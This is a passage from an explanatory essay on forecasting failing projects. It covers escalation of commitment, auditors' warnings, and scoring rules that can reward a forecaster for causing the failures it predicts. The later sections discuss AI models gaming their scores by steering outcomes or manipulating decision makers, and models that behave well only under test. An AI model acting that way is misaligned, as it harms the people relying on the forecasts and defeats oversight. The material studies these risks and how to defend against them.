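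The students had no careers or budgets at stake, and the experiments do not show how much these effects would matter in a real boardroom. How the effects work is also in some doubt, because the experimenters controlled the messenger's credibility and role but only measured how relevant the message seemed. A participant who had already decided to launch the system might have called the warning irrelevant to justify the decision.

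The relationship between the messenger and the manager may also matter. Some of the auditors in the 2001 interviews thought they did better when managers saw them as colleagues trying to help rather than as police officers. Sarens and Nuijten collected 11 cases in which managers continued despite an auditor's warning that the project was no longer viable. The auditor and the manager kept a solid working relationship in some cases and drifted apart in others. The auditors chose the cases and gave only their own side, and a manager might have said that a warning was wrong.

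These findings suggest that a forecasting system needs a human sponsor of its own. A dashboard that nobody has formally asked for is easy to dismiss. If the health authority's chief auditor has a written duty to report the forecast each month, at least the board can't object that reporting it is none of the auditor's business. The auditor should also be able to explain what would change the forecast, because a manager will find that more useful than the forecast alone.

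### Bad news that staff keep to themselves

Often nobody sends the warning. Some auditors in the 2001 interviews had kept quiet about projects they knew were in serious trouble because they feared for their jobs. One thought that telling an executive to cancel a favourite project would be career suicide. Researchers call this reluctance the mum effect.

Concealing a project's problems can be very expensive. In 1988 a subsidiary of American Airlines' parent company began building Confirm, a reservation system for flights, hotels and rental cars, with three partners and a budget of $55.7 million. The partners cancelled it in 1992 after spending $125 million. The subsidiary's chairman admitted that people in charge of the project had apparently concealed important technical and performance problems.

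Jensen and others argued in a 2011 study, cited by Meyer, that decision makers increasingly conceal bad news as a project nears completion. By then, the board has the least time to recover and may be most inclined to believe that everything is nearly finished.

A forecasting model can reveal some of the problems that staff keep quiet about to protect their jobs. But if it relies on the team's monthly reports, it will miss whatever the team leaves out, so it also needs records that other people keep. Staff also need a safe way to correct the model. If an engineer knows that a "completed" interface doesn't work, one confidential message could improve the forecast more than another year of training data.

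An organisation that punishes everyone whose project receives a bad forecast will soon have less information to forecast with. In 1987 Staw and Jerry Ross suggested limited protection for managers whose projects fail. These managers would keep their jobs, though perhaps not run another large project for a while. This makes it easier for managers to admit trouble, while failure still has consequences.

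### Whether people treat an AI's warning differently

Kockum's thesis *Understanding project managers' behaviour when using artificial intelligence for project control* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 project managers who had used AI to analyse their projects. Kockum treats the AI as an early warning system and examines how managers behave when a project is escalating. He proposes a "Wait Effect" to explain why managers who use AI continue with a troubled project, and an "Override AI bias" to explain why they pull back.

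Kockum identifies several influences on these reactions, including how unusual the project is, whether the AI explains its analysis, and whether some people know things that others don't. These might matter for the records system. A manager who thinks the project is unlike any other has a reason to dismiss a forecast based on other projects. Another manager might know that the supplier has just promised extra staff, and may be right to think the forecast is out of date. If the model gives only a number, nobody can tell which manager has the better argument.

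Kockum also suggests that trust in AI can reduce these biases. That would help only if the model is well calibrated, because a manager who trusts bad forecasts will cancel or rescue the wrong projects.

The interviews can show how managers explain their behaviour, but not whether the same managers would have responded differently to an auditor, or whether the warnings made their projects less likely to fail. An organisation could test the first question during management training by giving everyone the same written warning, telling half that it came from an auditor and half that it came from a model, and comparing their decisions. Nuijten studied auditors' warnings in similar experiments, varying whether the messenger was a partner or an opponent and whether the message described gains or losses.

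### Language models that decide whether to continue

Boards can also ask a language model what to do about a warning, or let several models make the decision. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether this brings its own risk of escalation. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini a version of Staw's task, in which it divided $20 million between two company divisions, one of which had kept declining after it received earlier funding.

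Working alone, the model showed little sign of escalation. It gave an average of $4.65 million to a declining division it had chosen and $5.18 million to one it had inherited. When the chosen division had done well, it gave over $14 million on average. Barkett and colleagues also had the model advise a finance chief who wanted to put more money into a declining division. The model did not support the plan in any of 500 trials.

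When two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages, they escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) if one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) if they were equals. When the model worked alone in the same situation, it never gave the declining division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

Barkett and colleagues did not say how large an allocation counted as escalation. They also reported that the pairs gave one particular division an average of 46.2% of the money in the first arrangement and 99.2% in the second, which exactly match the escalation rates. They reported an overall average of only 48.7%, but two groups of almost equal size with those averages would average about 73% overall. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and someone should repeat the experiment before an organisation relies on it.

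In a final test, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. The character was getting divorced, had a child's college fees to pay and owned stock options tied to the division. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. That could be escalation, but the options also gave the character a selfish reason to fund the division. The test had no comparison group without these pressures, so it can't separate the two explanations.

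Newer tests give a mixed picture, partly because they measure different things:

- Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found essentially no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B under any of twelve conditions, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. The scenarios stated outright that continuing had poor prospects.
- *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Arkes and Blumer's problem to a decision model called Jev. It refused to invest in all 2,000 trials, but past spending raised the probability it gave to investing by between 5 and 9 points.
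- *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested how long models stick with a goal they have chosen. Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did and GPT-5 persisted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs.

Xiao and Yu (2026) ran the broadest of the newer tests, reported in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They asked models to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Some runs started with a record of ten failed searches, and others with an equally long record of neutral searches. The record of failed searches made eight of nine models less likely to change strategy. The drop was 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next.

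Xiao and Yu detected no difference when they described the earlier work as someone else's rather than the model's own, which is unlike self-justification in people. Handing the decision to a new copy of the model may therefore not help if it receives the same long record of failed attempts. A short statement of the current position, the remaining cost and the options may be safer, although Xiao and Yu tested searches, not spending decisions.

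They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it, mostly because the model found less of the evidence against the suggestion. They detected no loss for Claude Opus 5. A sponsor who says, "I think we're past the worst, can you check?" may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who asks for the chance of failure.

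None of these newer tests repeats the investment task with pairs of models. The closest is *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), which reports that models in a group rarely reversed a position once they had stated it, with or without a hierarchy. This supports the worry that discussion can make a bad first opinion harder to change, but it doesn't support the large gap that Barkett and colleagues found between equal and unequal pairs. It would be sensible to have each model give its recommendation before it sees the others', and to keep those first answers.

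### How a prevented failure weakens the next warning

Suppose a manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the forecaster is sound, meaning that a project given a 70% warning has a 70% risk of failure. Otherwise the forecaster is alarmist, and the true risk is only 20%. The board responds to three 70% warnings by sending a rescue team, and all three projects succeed.

A manager who forgets about the rescues will think each success had a 30% chance if the forecaster was sound and an 80% chance if the forecaster was an alarmist. The manager's confidence that the forecaster is sound then drops from 80% to 60% after one success, 36% after two, and 17% after three.

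That conclusion is a mistake. Suppose a rescue cuts a real 70% risk to 20% but does nothing for a project whose risk was already 20%. A rescued project then has an 80% chance of success whether or not the forecaster is sound, so the three successes are no evidence about the forecaster, and the manager's confidence in it should have stayed at 80%.

Suppose the manager ignores the fourth warning and that project fails. The manager's confidence recovers to about 42%, but only because of a failure that heeding the warning could have prevented. The Cuellar, Keil and Johnson experiment suggests that a reputation for crying wolf makes the next warning less effective. A forecaster can gain that reputation even when its warnings are useful, because a warning that helps save a project can look like a false alarm.

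The best remedy is to update the forecast as soon as the board acts. If the log shows a 70% chance of failure in month ten and 20% in month twelve, when the rescue team arrived, a success is consistent with the latest forecast. The manager can also see why the number changed. This protects a sound forecaster from unfair blame without giving an alarmist credit for preventing failures that were never likely.

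### Designing the warning

The evidence for different design choices varies. Experiments support using a credible messenger with a clear role and setting a stopping rule in advance. The case for a particular threshold rests mostly on arithmetic, and the case for requiring a reply mostly on common sense.

**Recipient.** At least one person who receives the warning should have the power to change or stop the project and should not have championed it. Hong Kong's government, for example, refers flagged projects to senior officials. Staw and Ross suggested replacing the original decision makers, which should remove their need to justify themselves. But FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, includes a 2022 study of whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation, and classes its result as mixed. Having an independent person review the warning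 is probably enough. The project manager should see it at the same time, because a manager who first hears of it from an angry board member is unlikely to think of the forecaster as a partner.

**Threshold.** A low threshold for issuing warnings catches more failures but produces more false alarms. Suppose an organisation has 100 projects. Without any warning, 40 have a 10% risk of failure, 30 have a 30% risk, 20 have a 60% risk and 10 have an 80% risk, so on average 33 would fail.

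| Send a warning at | Warnings | Would have failed | Would have succeeded anyway | Failures with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 29 | 31 | 4 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 25 |

A board that receives 60 warnings, half of them unnecessary, may soon stop reading them, but one that receives only ten will be surprised by 25 failures. The organisation could send project managers every forecast of 30% or more and send the board only those of 60% or more. Project managers can often make simple checks that would not justify the board's time.

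The warning should state the main reason for the forecast in terms the manager can check. Even the project's name might influence the decision. Benschop, Nuijten and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Project Names on Escalation of Commitment*, found that positive names produced warmer feelings, which made people more willing to continue a failing information-systems project. The warning can easily use a project number instead. It should also avoid assigning blame, since a sponsor whose reputation is threatened has another reason to resist.

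**Attached action.** A warning is easier to answer if it compares the present plan with at least one realistic alternative. If stopping is an option, it should also include the cost of stopping. Staw and Ross recommended showing decision makers that cost before the project starts, and Meyer suggests showing it again at every major review. For the records project, the notice might read:

> Project 114 is in month ten. If the present plan continues, the chance of failure is 70%. If a specialist team starts by month twelve, the chance is 20%. The team would cost 1.5 million euros. Finishing without it would cost about 37 million more, and the finished system would be worth about 45 million. The main problem is that two supplier deliveries are four months late. Please record a decision and the reason for it within fourteen days.

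**Duty to reply.** Requiring a reply makes a warning harder to ignore, though the board can still overrule it. "We have read this and are continuing because the supplier delivered yesterday" is a good reply, and the forecaster can check it. A public reply may commit the sponsor more firmly to the project, which would fit Mattei's finding that people persist to protect their reputations. A short private reply, with a date for reviewing the decision, carries less of that risk.

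**Stopping rule.** Before the project starts, the organisation can decide what results would make it stop or change course. Meyer reports that in 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways of reducing escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project, and that setting minimum targets in advance worked best. The health authority might agree that if fewer than four in ten clinics can use the system by month twenty, an independent reviewer will compare the remaining cost with the expected benefit. Under the same agreement, the board would stop the project if the cost was higher.

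A rule that stopped the project automatically when its total cost passed 44 million would be worse, because the system might need only one more million to finish. A rule based on the forecast alone would give the team a strong reason to alter the data behind it. Clinic logins are harder to fake, and everyone can agree on how to count them before there is any bad news.

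## Scoring forecasts without rewarding failure

A buyer who wants accurate forecasts might pay a bonus for a low Brier score, or try several models and keep the one that scores best. This works for forecasting rain, but it can reward a project forecaster for helping the project fail, because certain failure is easy to predict.

### Why the Brier score normally rewards honesty

If a project's chance of failure is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected Brier score is

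q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the penalty for announcing the wrong chance of failure. The second term comes from the project's unpredictability. It is highest, at 0.25, when q is 50%, and falls to zero as failure becomes impossible or certain.

A forecaster whose announcement cannot affect the project cannot change the second term, so it can improve its expected score only by moving p closer to q. If the true chance is 60%, announcing 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, announcing 70% gives 0.25 and announcing 90% gives 0.33. A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest announcement gets the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement does worse.

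The proof needs q to stay the same whatever the forecaster announces. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that states the assumption outright: neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules relies on it too. When people react to the forecast, q becomes g(p), the response curve, and the expected score becomes

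(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p))

Changing p now changes both terms. A forecaster can lower the second by announcing a figure that pushes the chance of failure towards 0% or 100%, and the Brier score is equally good in either case.

### Scores for the two threshold examples

For the project whose funders withdraw if the announced chance of failure reaches 50%, forecasts of 30% and 95% both match the resulting chance of failure. Neither is penalised for inaccuracy, and an auditor who checked calibration would find nothing wrong with either. Their scores differ only because the outcome is less predictable after the first forecast (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21) than after the second (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). A contract that paid €1,000 for every 0.01 below the 0.25 baseline would pay an average of €4,000 for the 30% forecast, which keeps the funders, and €20,250 for the 95% forecast, which drives them away.

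In the other example, the board sends a rescue team if the forecast reaches 50%, which cuts the share of projects that fail from 60% to 20%. A forecast of exactly 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the project fails, and a forecast of 49.9% has an expected score of 0.2502. The forecast that triggers the rescue scores better by only 0.0002, a tiny reward for preventing forty failures in every hundred projects, and a small change in the board's threshold would reverse the difference.

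| Rule | Announced chance | Projects that fail | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders leave at 50% | 30% | 30% | 0.2100 |
| Funders leave at 50% | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Rescue starts at 50% | 49.9% | 60% | 0.2502 |
| Rescue starts at 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.2500 |
| Rescue starts at 55% | 54.9% | 60% | 0.2426 |
| Rescue starts at 55% | 55% | 20% | 0.2825 |

With a rescue threshold of 55%, a forecaster who wants a good score should state a risk just below 55% and let the projects fail. Stating the 60% risk that projects face without a warning would trigger the rescue and score 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 baseline.

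### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

People often respond more smoothly than this. Oesterheld and colleagues analyzed this case, assuming that the forecaster knows the response curve and wants only to maximize its expected score, while whoever chooses the scoring rule does not know the curve. They count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent.

They proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule, and any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response curve on which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but a different forecast scores better. If the response curve is smooth and drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. This happens because moving the forecast one percentage point away from the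 truth adds a squared penalty of only 0.0001, while the resulting shift in the failure rate can improve the score by more than that.

The size of the lie has a limit if the curve has no jumps. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between the announced and actual chance is at most the steepness of the curve multiplied by the announcement's distance from 50%. The 2.2-point gap for the records project is exactly at this limit, because its curve has a slope of −0.4 and its best-scoring forecast is 5.6 points from 50%. With a slope of 0.5, the gap could reach 25 points. In simulations with straight-line curves, the worst cases reached the limit for slopes up to 0.5. The limit does not apply when a board or funder has a sharp threshold, because the curve then has a jump.

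For yes-or-no forecasts, a different scoring rule can shrink the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth, but it penalizes some errors far more heavily than others. Oesterheld and colleagues used a rule in which the stakes rise exponentially with the announced chance. If the slope is never steeper than 0.4, such a rule can keep the gap within five percentage points by penalizing an error near 70% about 25 times as heavily as the same error near 30%. Keeping it within one point requires a ratio of nearly nine million. They proved that every rule with a tight guarantee has similarly lopsided stakes. With three or more possible outcomes, such as on time, late and abandoned, no proper rule can bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero.

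When several forecasts would come true, these lopsided rules give the best score to either the highest or the lowest. A sponsor could choose the version that favours the lowest chance of failure, so 30% would score better in the funding example. But this would give the forecaster a reason to bring about success as well as predict it.

### Flat pay and audits

The simplest remedy is to stop paying forecasters for accuracy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considered forecasters who face an audit and are more likely to be penalized the further their forecast is from what they believe. In one of his models, announcing a forecast moves the actual chance part of the way towards the announced one. If it moves a fifth of the way, a forecaster with a Brier-score bonus who believes the chance is 70% does best to announce about 77%. An audit with an expected penalty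 equal to the squared gap between belief and announcement lowers that to 72.5%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 70%, but no penalty brings it to exactly 70% while the bonus remains.

A flat fee removes the reason to lie, since the forecaster can affect only the penalty. This could suit a consultancy, whose emails and working papers would show an auditor what its staff believed. Chan saw no clear way to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and an auditor may not recognise a wrong forecast that looks plausible. A flat fee also gives the consultancy no financial reason to put extra work into improving its honest forecast.

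### Scoring only the forecasts nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to keep paying for accuracy. An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that only answers questions. They worried that a very capable one could manipulate people through its answers, and designed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove the incentive. It works in four steps:

1. The oracle produces its answer.
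2. A random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
3. If people will see the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero, whatever happens afterwards.
4. If the answer stays sealed, an automatic system waits for the real result and scores the answer with a proper rule.

The oracle earns a reward only for sealed answers, which cannot change the result. It therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. For a project, that is the risk of failure if the team gets no warning.

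This works well in both threshold examples. If the funders would stay without a forecast, the oracle announces 30% and they stay. For the other project, it announces 60% and the board sends the team. Only 20% of the rescued projects fail, so the released forecasts will often look wrong, but those results do not count towards the score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on sealed forecasts, which nobody read, but not on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come true, but the training never rewarded it.

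The cost is that some projects get no warning. If the authority seals one forecast in ten across a hundred projects like the rescue example, six of the ten sealed projects will fail instead of two. At 10 million euros per failure and 1.5 million per rescue, those four extra failures cost 40 million, less 15 million saved on rescue teams. An authority with a dozen projects a year would also get only about one scored result a year. (It could use the same sealed cases to measure what its warnings change.)

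Sealing also has to cover every forecaster. If the board can't read the first model's answer and asks a second model the same question, the first answer should account for the effect of the second, so it no longer describes a project that nobody warned about. A manager who doesn't know about the sealing could undermine it by pasting the plan into a chatbot. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that doesn't withhold real warnings, because the unread answers occur only inside the system's planning model. The forecast then depends on how well that model represents a world without the forecast, and there are no sealed results to check it against.

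Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This would not help with the funders, because the answer "likely to fail" is enough to make them leave. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking such an oracle questions whose answers can come true because the oracle gave them.

### Scoring a forecast for each action

Even when no single announced probability of failure can be accurate, a forecaster can give an accurate probability of failure for each possible action. But an ordinary scoring rule can still reward the forecaster for lying about the actions nobody takes.

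Suppose a project has a 90% risk of failure, which a rescue would cut to 50%. If a forecaster reports both risks honestly, the board approves the rescue and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If another forecaster falsely says the risk would be 90% even with a rescue, the board doesn't pay for one, the project probably fails, and the expected score is 0.09, which is lower and therefore better. Because the rescue never happens, no result can show that the forecast about it was false.

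The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that if a decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will be honest. Boeken and colleagues extended the result to cases where the decision maker might respond to forecasts in other ways.

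Yiling Chen and others proposed a remedy in 2011 that relies on chance. The board takes the best-looking action most of the time but sometimes takes another, and the authority divides each score by the probability of the action that the board took. In the example, suppose the board follows the forecasts nine times in ten. An honest forecaster's expected score is then

0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.34

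The probabilities cancel, so each action contributes equally to the expected score, however often the board chooses it. The liar's expected score is 0.50, because the claim about the rescue is now sometimes checked against a result and scores badly.

At the same prices, skipping a useful rescue one time in ten costs the authority 25 million euros per hundred projects. Making the random choice rarer reduces this cost but makes the score erratic, because a single result from an action taken one time in a hundred counts a hundred times. A board would also have trouble explaining that it cancelled a hospital at random to keep its forecaster honest. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a person often cannot commit to taking a very bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities the method needs.

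Boeken and colleagues offer another correction, which subtracts the part of the score that comes from unpredictability. For a group of n projects with the same forecast f and the same action, of which a fraction r fail, the corrected score is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

On average, this score equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true failure rate, so it does not reward making projects easier to predict. Twenty projects, each given a 30% chance of failure, would score about −0.01 if six failed and about 0.08 if twelve did.

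The correction removes the incentive to drive the funders away, since 30% and 95% both have an expected score of zero, but it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 30%. It also needs several comparable projects for every action. If an authority instead pools all projects that received the same forecast, forecasters get no reward for telling riskier projects from safer ones. A forecaster who says 50% for every project and one who correctly separates the 10% risks from the 90% risks would both score about zero.

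The correction would do harm if a single figure is announced and a forecast of 50% or more triggers a rescue. A forecast of 49.9% leads to a 60% chance of failure, an error of about 10 points, while a forecast of 50% leads to a 20% chance, an error of 30 points. The correction therefore gives a better score to the forecast that prevents the rescue. The guarantee that Boeken and colleagues proved applies only when an accurate forecast exists, and here none does.

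### Competing forecasters

Hudson avoids the lottery by using at least two forecasters. Each estimates the risk for every action, and the authority pays each one for being more accurate than its rivals about the action the board takes. With two forecasters and the Brier score, each one's result is its own score minus its rival's. Steering the board towards an easily predicted action improves both scores by the same amount, so neither forecaster gains.

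Hudson's main version also requires the board to be optimistic, meaning it believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. In the rescue example, suppose one forecaster honestly gives a 50% risk of failure with a rescue and the other falsely says 90%. The board believes the 50% forecast and sends the team. The honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 and the liar 0.41, so the liar loses by 0.16. A forecaster who instead falsely says the risk is only 10% without a rescue gets the board to carry on, but then loses by 0.64. If both forecasters tell the same lie about the rescue, either can win by switching to the truth.

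Hudson proved that the board takes its preferred action in every equilibrium, where no forecaster could do better by changing only their own forecasts. Both forecasters are honest about that action, though they may be somewhat inaccurate about the others. With exactly two forecasters, the board can use the average of their forecasts instead of the more favourable one, if its preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proved that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only those that use this kind of direct competition can guarantee the result.

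The proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information and know the true chances. Real forecasters do not. For example, an engineer who has just heard that a supplier is insolvent has very different information from a model that reads monthly accounts. Hudson tested competition between forecasters in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training deliberately let models profit from influencing a decision maker. Ordinary training made the models more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When models were trained to compete, both their accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

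Running the same model twice is a cheap way to get two forecasters, but the second may add little. If both copies overlook the same fault in the plan, neither can win by pointing it out. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that 1,000 agents based on one language model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters on yes-or-no questions, and that mixing different models made the agents much less alike.

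### Paying for project results

The authority could also ignore accuracy and pay the forecaster when projects do well. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied this in 2020. In their scheme, the forecaster in effect chooses the action and receives a share of the value it produces. This would give the forecaster an incentive to make forecasts that keep the funders in place and let the rescue go ahead.

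The forecast is then much less informative. Announcing 30%, 10% or 0% keeps the funders equally well, so the forecaster earns the same for all three, and a treasurer who relies on the 0% forecast will set aside far too little money. Boeken and colleagues showed how to recover an accurate forecast for the action the board takes, by adding an accuracy bonus too small for the forecaster to gain by steering the board to a worse action. The rescue that cuts a 90% risk to 50% is worth €2.5 million after its cost. If the forecaster receives 0.1% of a project's value, talking the board out of the rescue loses €2,500 in expected pay, and an accuracy bonus of up to €2,000 would not cover that loss. But whoever sets the bonus must first know the smallest difference in value between the available actions.

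Someone also has to decide how much each result is worth. If the authority pays for success and ignores the cost of rescues, the forecaster will recommend a rescue for every project, even those a rescue would barely help. If success means staying within budget, the forecaster gains from a larger budget just as the sponsor does. An independent forecaster with a stake in the result starts to have much the same reasons as the project team to redefine failure.

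Results also arrive late. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* describes a hypothetical model whose developers could reward it based on real outcomes only for forecasts that resolved within about a month. On longer-term questions, its answers impressed a human judge but were less accurate than its short-term record suggested they should be. An authority overseeing a thirty-month project faces the same temptation to reward a persuasive report instead of waiting for the result, whichever scoring method it chooses.

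The table compares what the main methods reward in the two examples, assuming that without a forecast the funders would stay and the board would send no team.

| Method | Funders leave at 50% | Rescue starts at 50% | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score on released forecasts | 95%, so the funders leave | 50%, by a margin of 0.0002 | Can reward failure |
| Score only sealed forecasts | 30% | 60%, so the team goes | Some projects get no warning |
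| Forecast for each action, with random choice | 30% if they stay, 95% if they leave | 60% without the team, 20% with it | Someone must sometimes take the worse action |
| Competing forecasters | 30% if they stay, 95% if they leave | 60% without the team, 20% with it | Needs two forecasters with much the same information |
| Pay for project results | Anything below 50% | Anything from 50% upwards | The figure is no use to a treasurer |

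For most organisations, the best starting point is a separate forecast for each possible action, with a flat fee and no bonus based on live scores. Sealing forecasts makes more sense for small projects in a large portfolio, where a missed warning does little harm and results come in quickly.

### Models trained on past results and models rewarded on live ones

A forecasting model can influence a project even if its training never rewarded it for doing so. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes a language model trained on about 10,000 questions about events between August 2024 and December 2025. The developers already knew the outcomes, but the model had to predict them. Its forecasts could not change those outcomes, so training could not reward it for steering events. The same is true of a project forecaster trained on finished projects. It may still alarm a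 project's funders with a mistaken forecast, but its training did not reward it for doing so.

The situation changes when live results determine which model is kept. Imagine a vendor with two versions of a model, each used on a hundred projects whose funders leave if the announced risk of failure reaches 50%. The first version puts the risk at 30%, while a fault makes the second put it at 95%. When the results arrive, the second version has the better score, 0.0475 against 0.21, so the vendor keeps it. The vendor has then selected a model that causes projects to fail, although nobody intended this and neither model planned it.

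In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated a similar effect with small models. In one test, a model predicted two numbers. Setting one prediction too high made that prediction worse but made the other number easier to predict at the next step. Models trained in the ordinary way did not do this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. With this loop, the models often learned to set the first prediction too high, especially when there were many copies, even though the measure of accuracy had not changed.

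Krueger and colleagues called the incentive hidden when a learning method does not act on it, and warned that a seemingly harmless change to the training could make the method start acting on it. In a second test, a simpler method that learned from its own past choices failed in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. Moving models between copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit later from their own influence, largely solved the problem in these small tests but not in a simulated news recommender. It would not help the vendor, because each forecast affects the project used to score it. The vendor should compare the two versions on finished projects that neither version influenced.

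Training on past data is not a complete defence. Hudson suggests that a capable model might learn to pursue good scores in general, and continue to do so in use once it detects that it can influence results. A model that searches possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score could also find, by itself, forecasts that steer the outcome.

### Tests on current models

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) examined one part of this problem, whether language models forecast better when a prompt offers them betting rewards. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.5%, but the pilot was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Telling a model about a score in a prompt is also a much weaker intervention than using the score to train it.

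*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested for a different bias, whether models favour their own ideas when predicting results. This would matter if a model helped to plan a project and then forecast its result. Five leading models predicted how ideas for improving machine learning systems would turn out, including some of their own, and showed no sign of this bias. However, the tasks were small and the predictions did not affect the results.

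The set-up in *Machine Spirits* (2026) is closer because it combines a reward for accuracy with influence over the result. Language models advise imaginary pension funds on a share price and earn more for more accurate forecasts. A higher forecast makes a fund buy more shares, which raises the price. But a model that raises its forecasts as the price rises may only be predicting what the other models will do. To tell whether it is steering the price, a researcher would have to compare its forecasts with those it makes when they cannot move the price.

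As of December 2026, nobody appears to have shown that a deployed project forecaster influences outcomes to improve its score. The main examples in the surveys by Kehrenberg and colleagues and by Fybish and Susnjak come from lending, schools, car navigation and hospitals. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to detect.

Before signing a contract, a buyer can test whether a model's forecast depends on who will read it. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that are identical except that one states what the answer is for. The buyer could write a similar pair about a project whose funders will leave if the forecast chance of failure reaches 50%. Both prompts would promise a Brier score, but one would state that the funders will read the forecast and the other that it will stay sealed. If the model forecasts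 30% when sealed and 95% when the funders will read it, the buyer should ask the model to explain the difference, and should not let live scores decide the model's future. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model trained not to manipulate people in practice scenarios may learn to behave well only in those scenarios, as a contributor to the online discussion *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* warns. The buyer should therefore vary the story and keep the test cases away from the vendor.

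## Measuring what the forecasts changed

After a few years with a forecasting model, the people paying for it need to know whether it correctly predicts how likely projects are to fail without a warning, whether its warnings change what happens to projects, and whether that change is worth the cost.

A model may accurately estimate the risk that a project would fail without a warning, yet change nothing because boards ignore it. A badly calibrated model may do some good if its false alarms lead boards to examine projects they had neglected. Warnings can prevent failures and still waste money if the rescues cost more than the failures would have.

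Vendors usually offer a record of their forecasts' accuracy on finished projects. Nobody working on those projects received a warning, so the record can't show what warnings change or whether the change is worth paying for. It is evidence of how likely projects are to fail without a warning only if their results would have been the same whatever their initial estimates.

### One NASA project, two estimates

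Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, tested that condition with a version of the simulation he had built with Madnick. His test case was a NASA project to write control software for a satellite. NASA had expected the software to have 16,000 instructions and to take 1,100 man-days of work over 320 working days. The finished software had 24,400 instructions and took 2,200 man-days over 380 days. The simulation closely reproduced the project's history when it started from NASA's estimates.

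Abdel-Hamid then imagined NASA choosing between COCOMO, a published formula that estimates from the size of the program, and a fictional estimating tool named WHIZ. He gave both tools the true size of the software and scored their estimates in the usual way, against what the project had actually taken. Then he reran the simulated project from the start with each tool's estimate as the plan.

| | WHIZ | COCOMO |
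|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3,500 man-days, 237 days | 1,305 man-days, 237 days |
| Error against the original result | 59% on cost, 38% on time | 41% on cost, 38% on time |
| Result of the rerun | 3,516 man-days, 243 days | 2,588 man-days, 316 days |
| Error against the rerun | 0.5% on cost, 2.5% on time | 50% on cost, 25% on time |

COCOMO's estimate was closer to the historical result, but WHIZ's was much closer to the result of the rerun. Because WHIZ's estimate was larger, the simulated managers hired a big team early and kept it, so the project used almost exactly the labour WHIZ had predicted. With COCOMO's estimate, they started with too few people and hired late.

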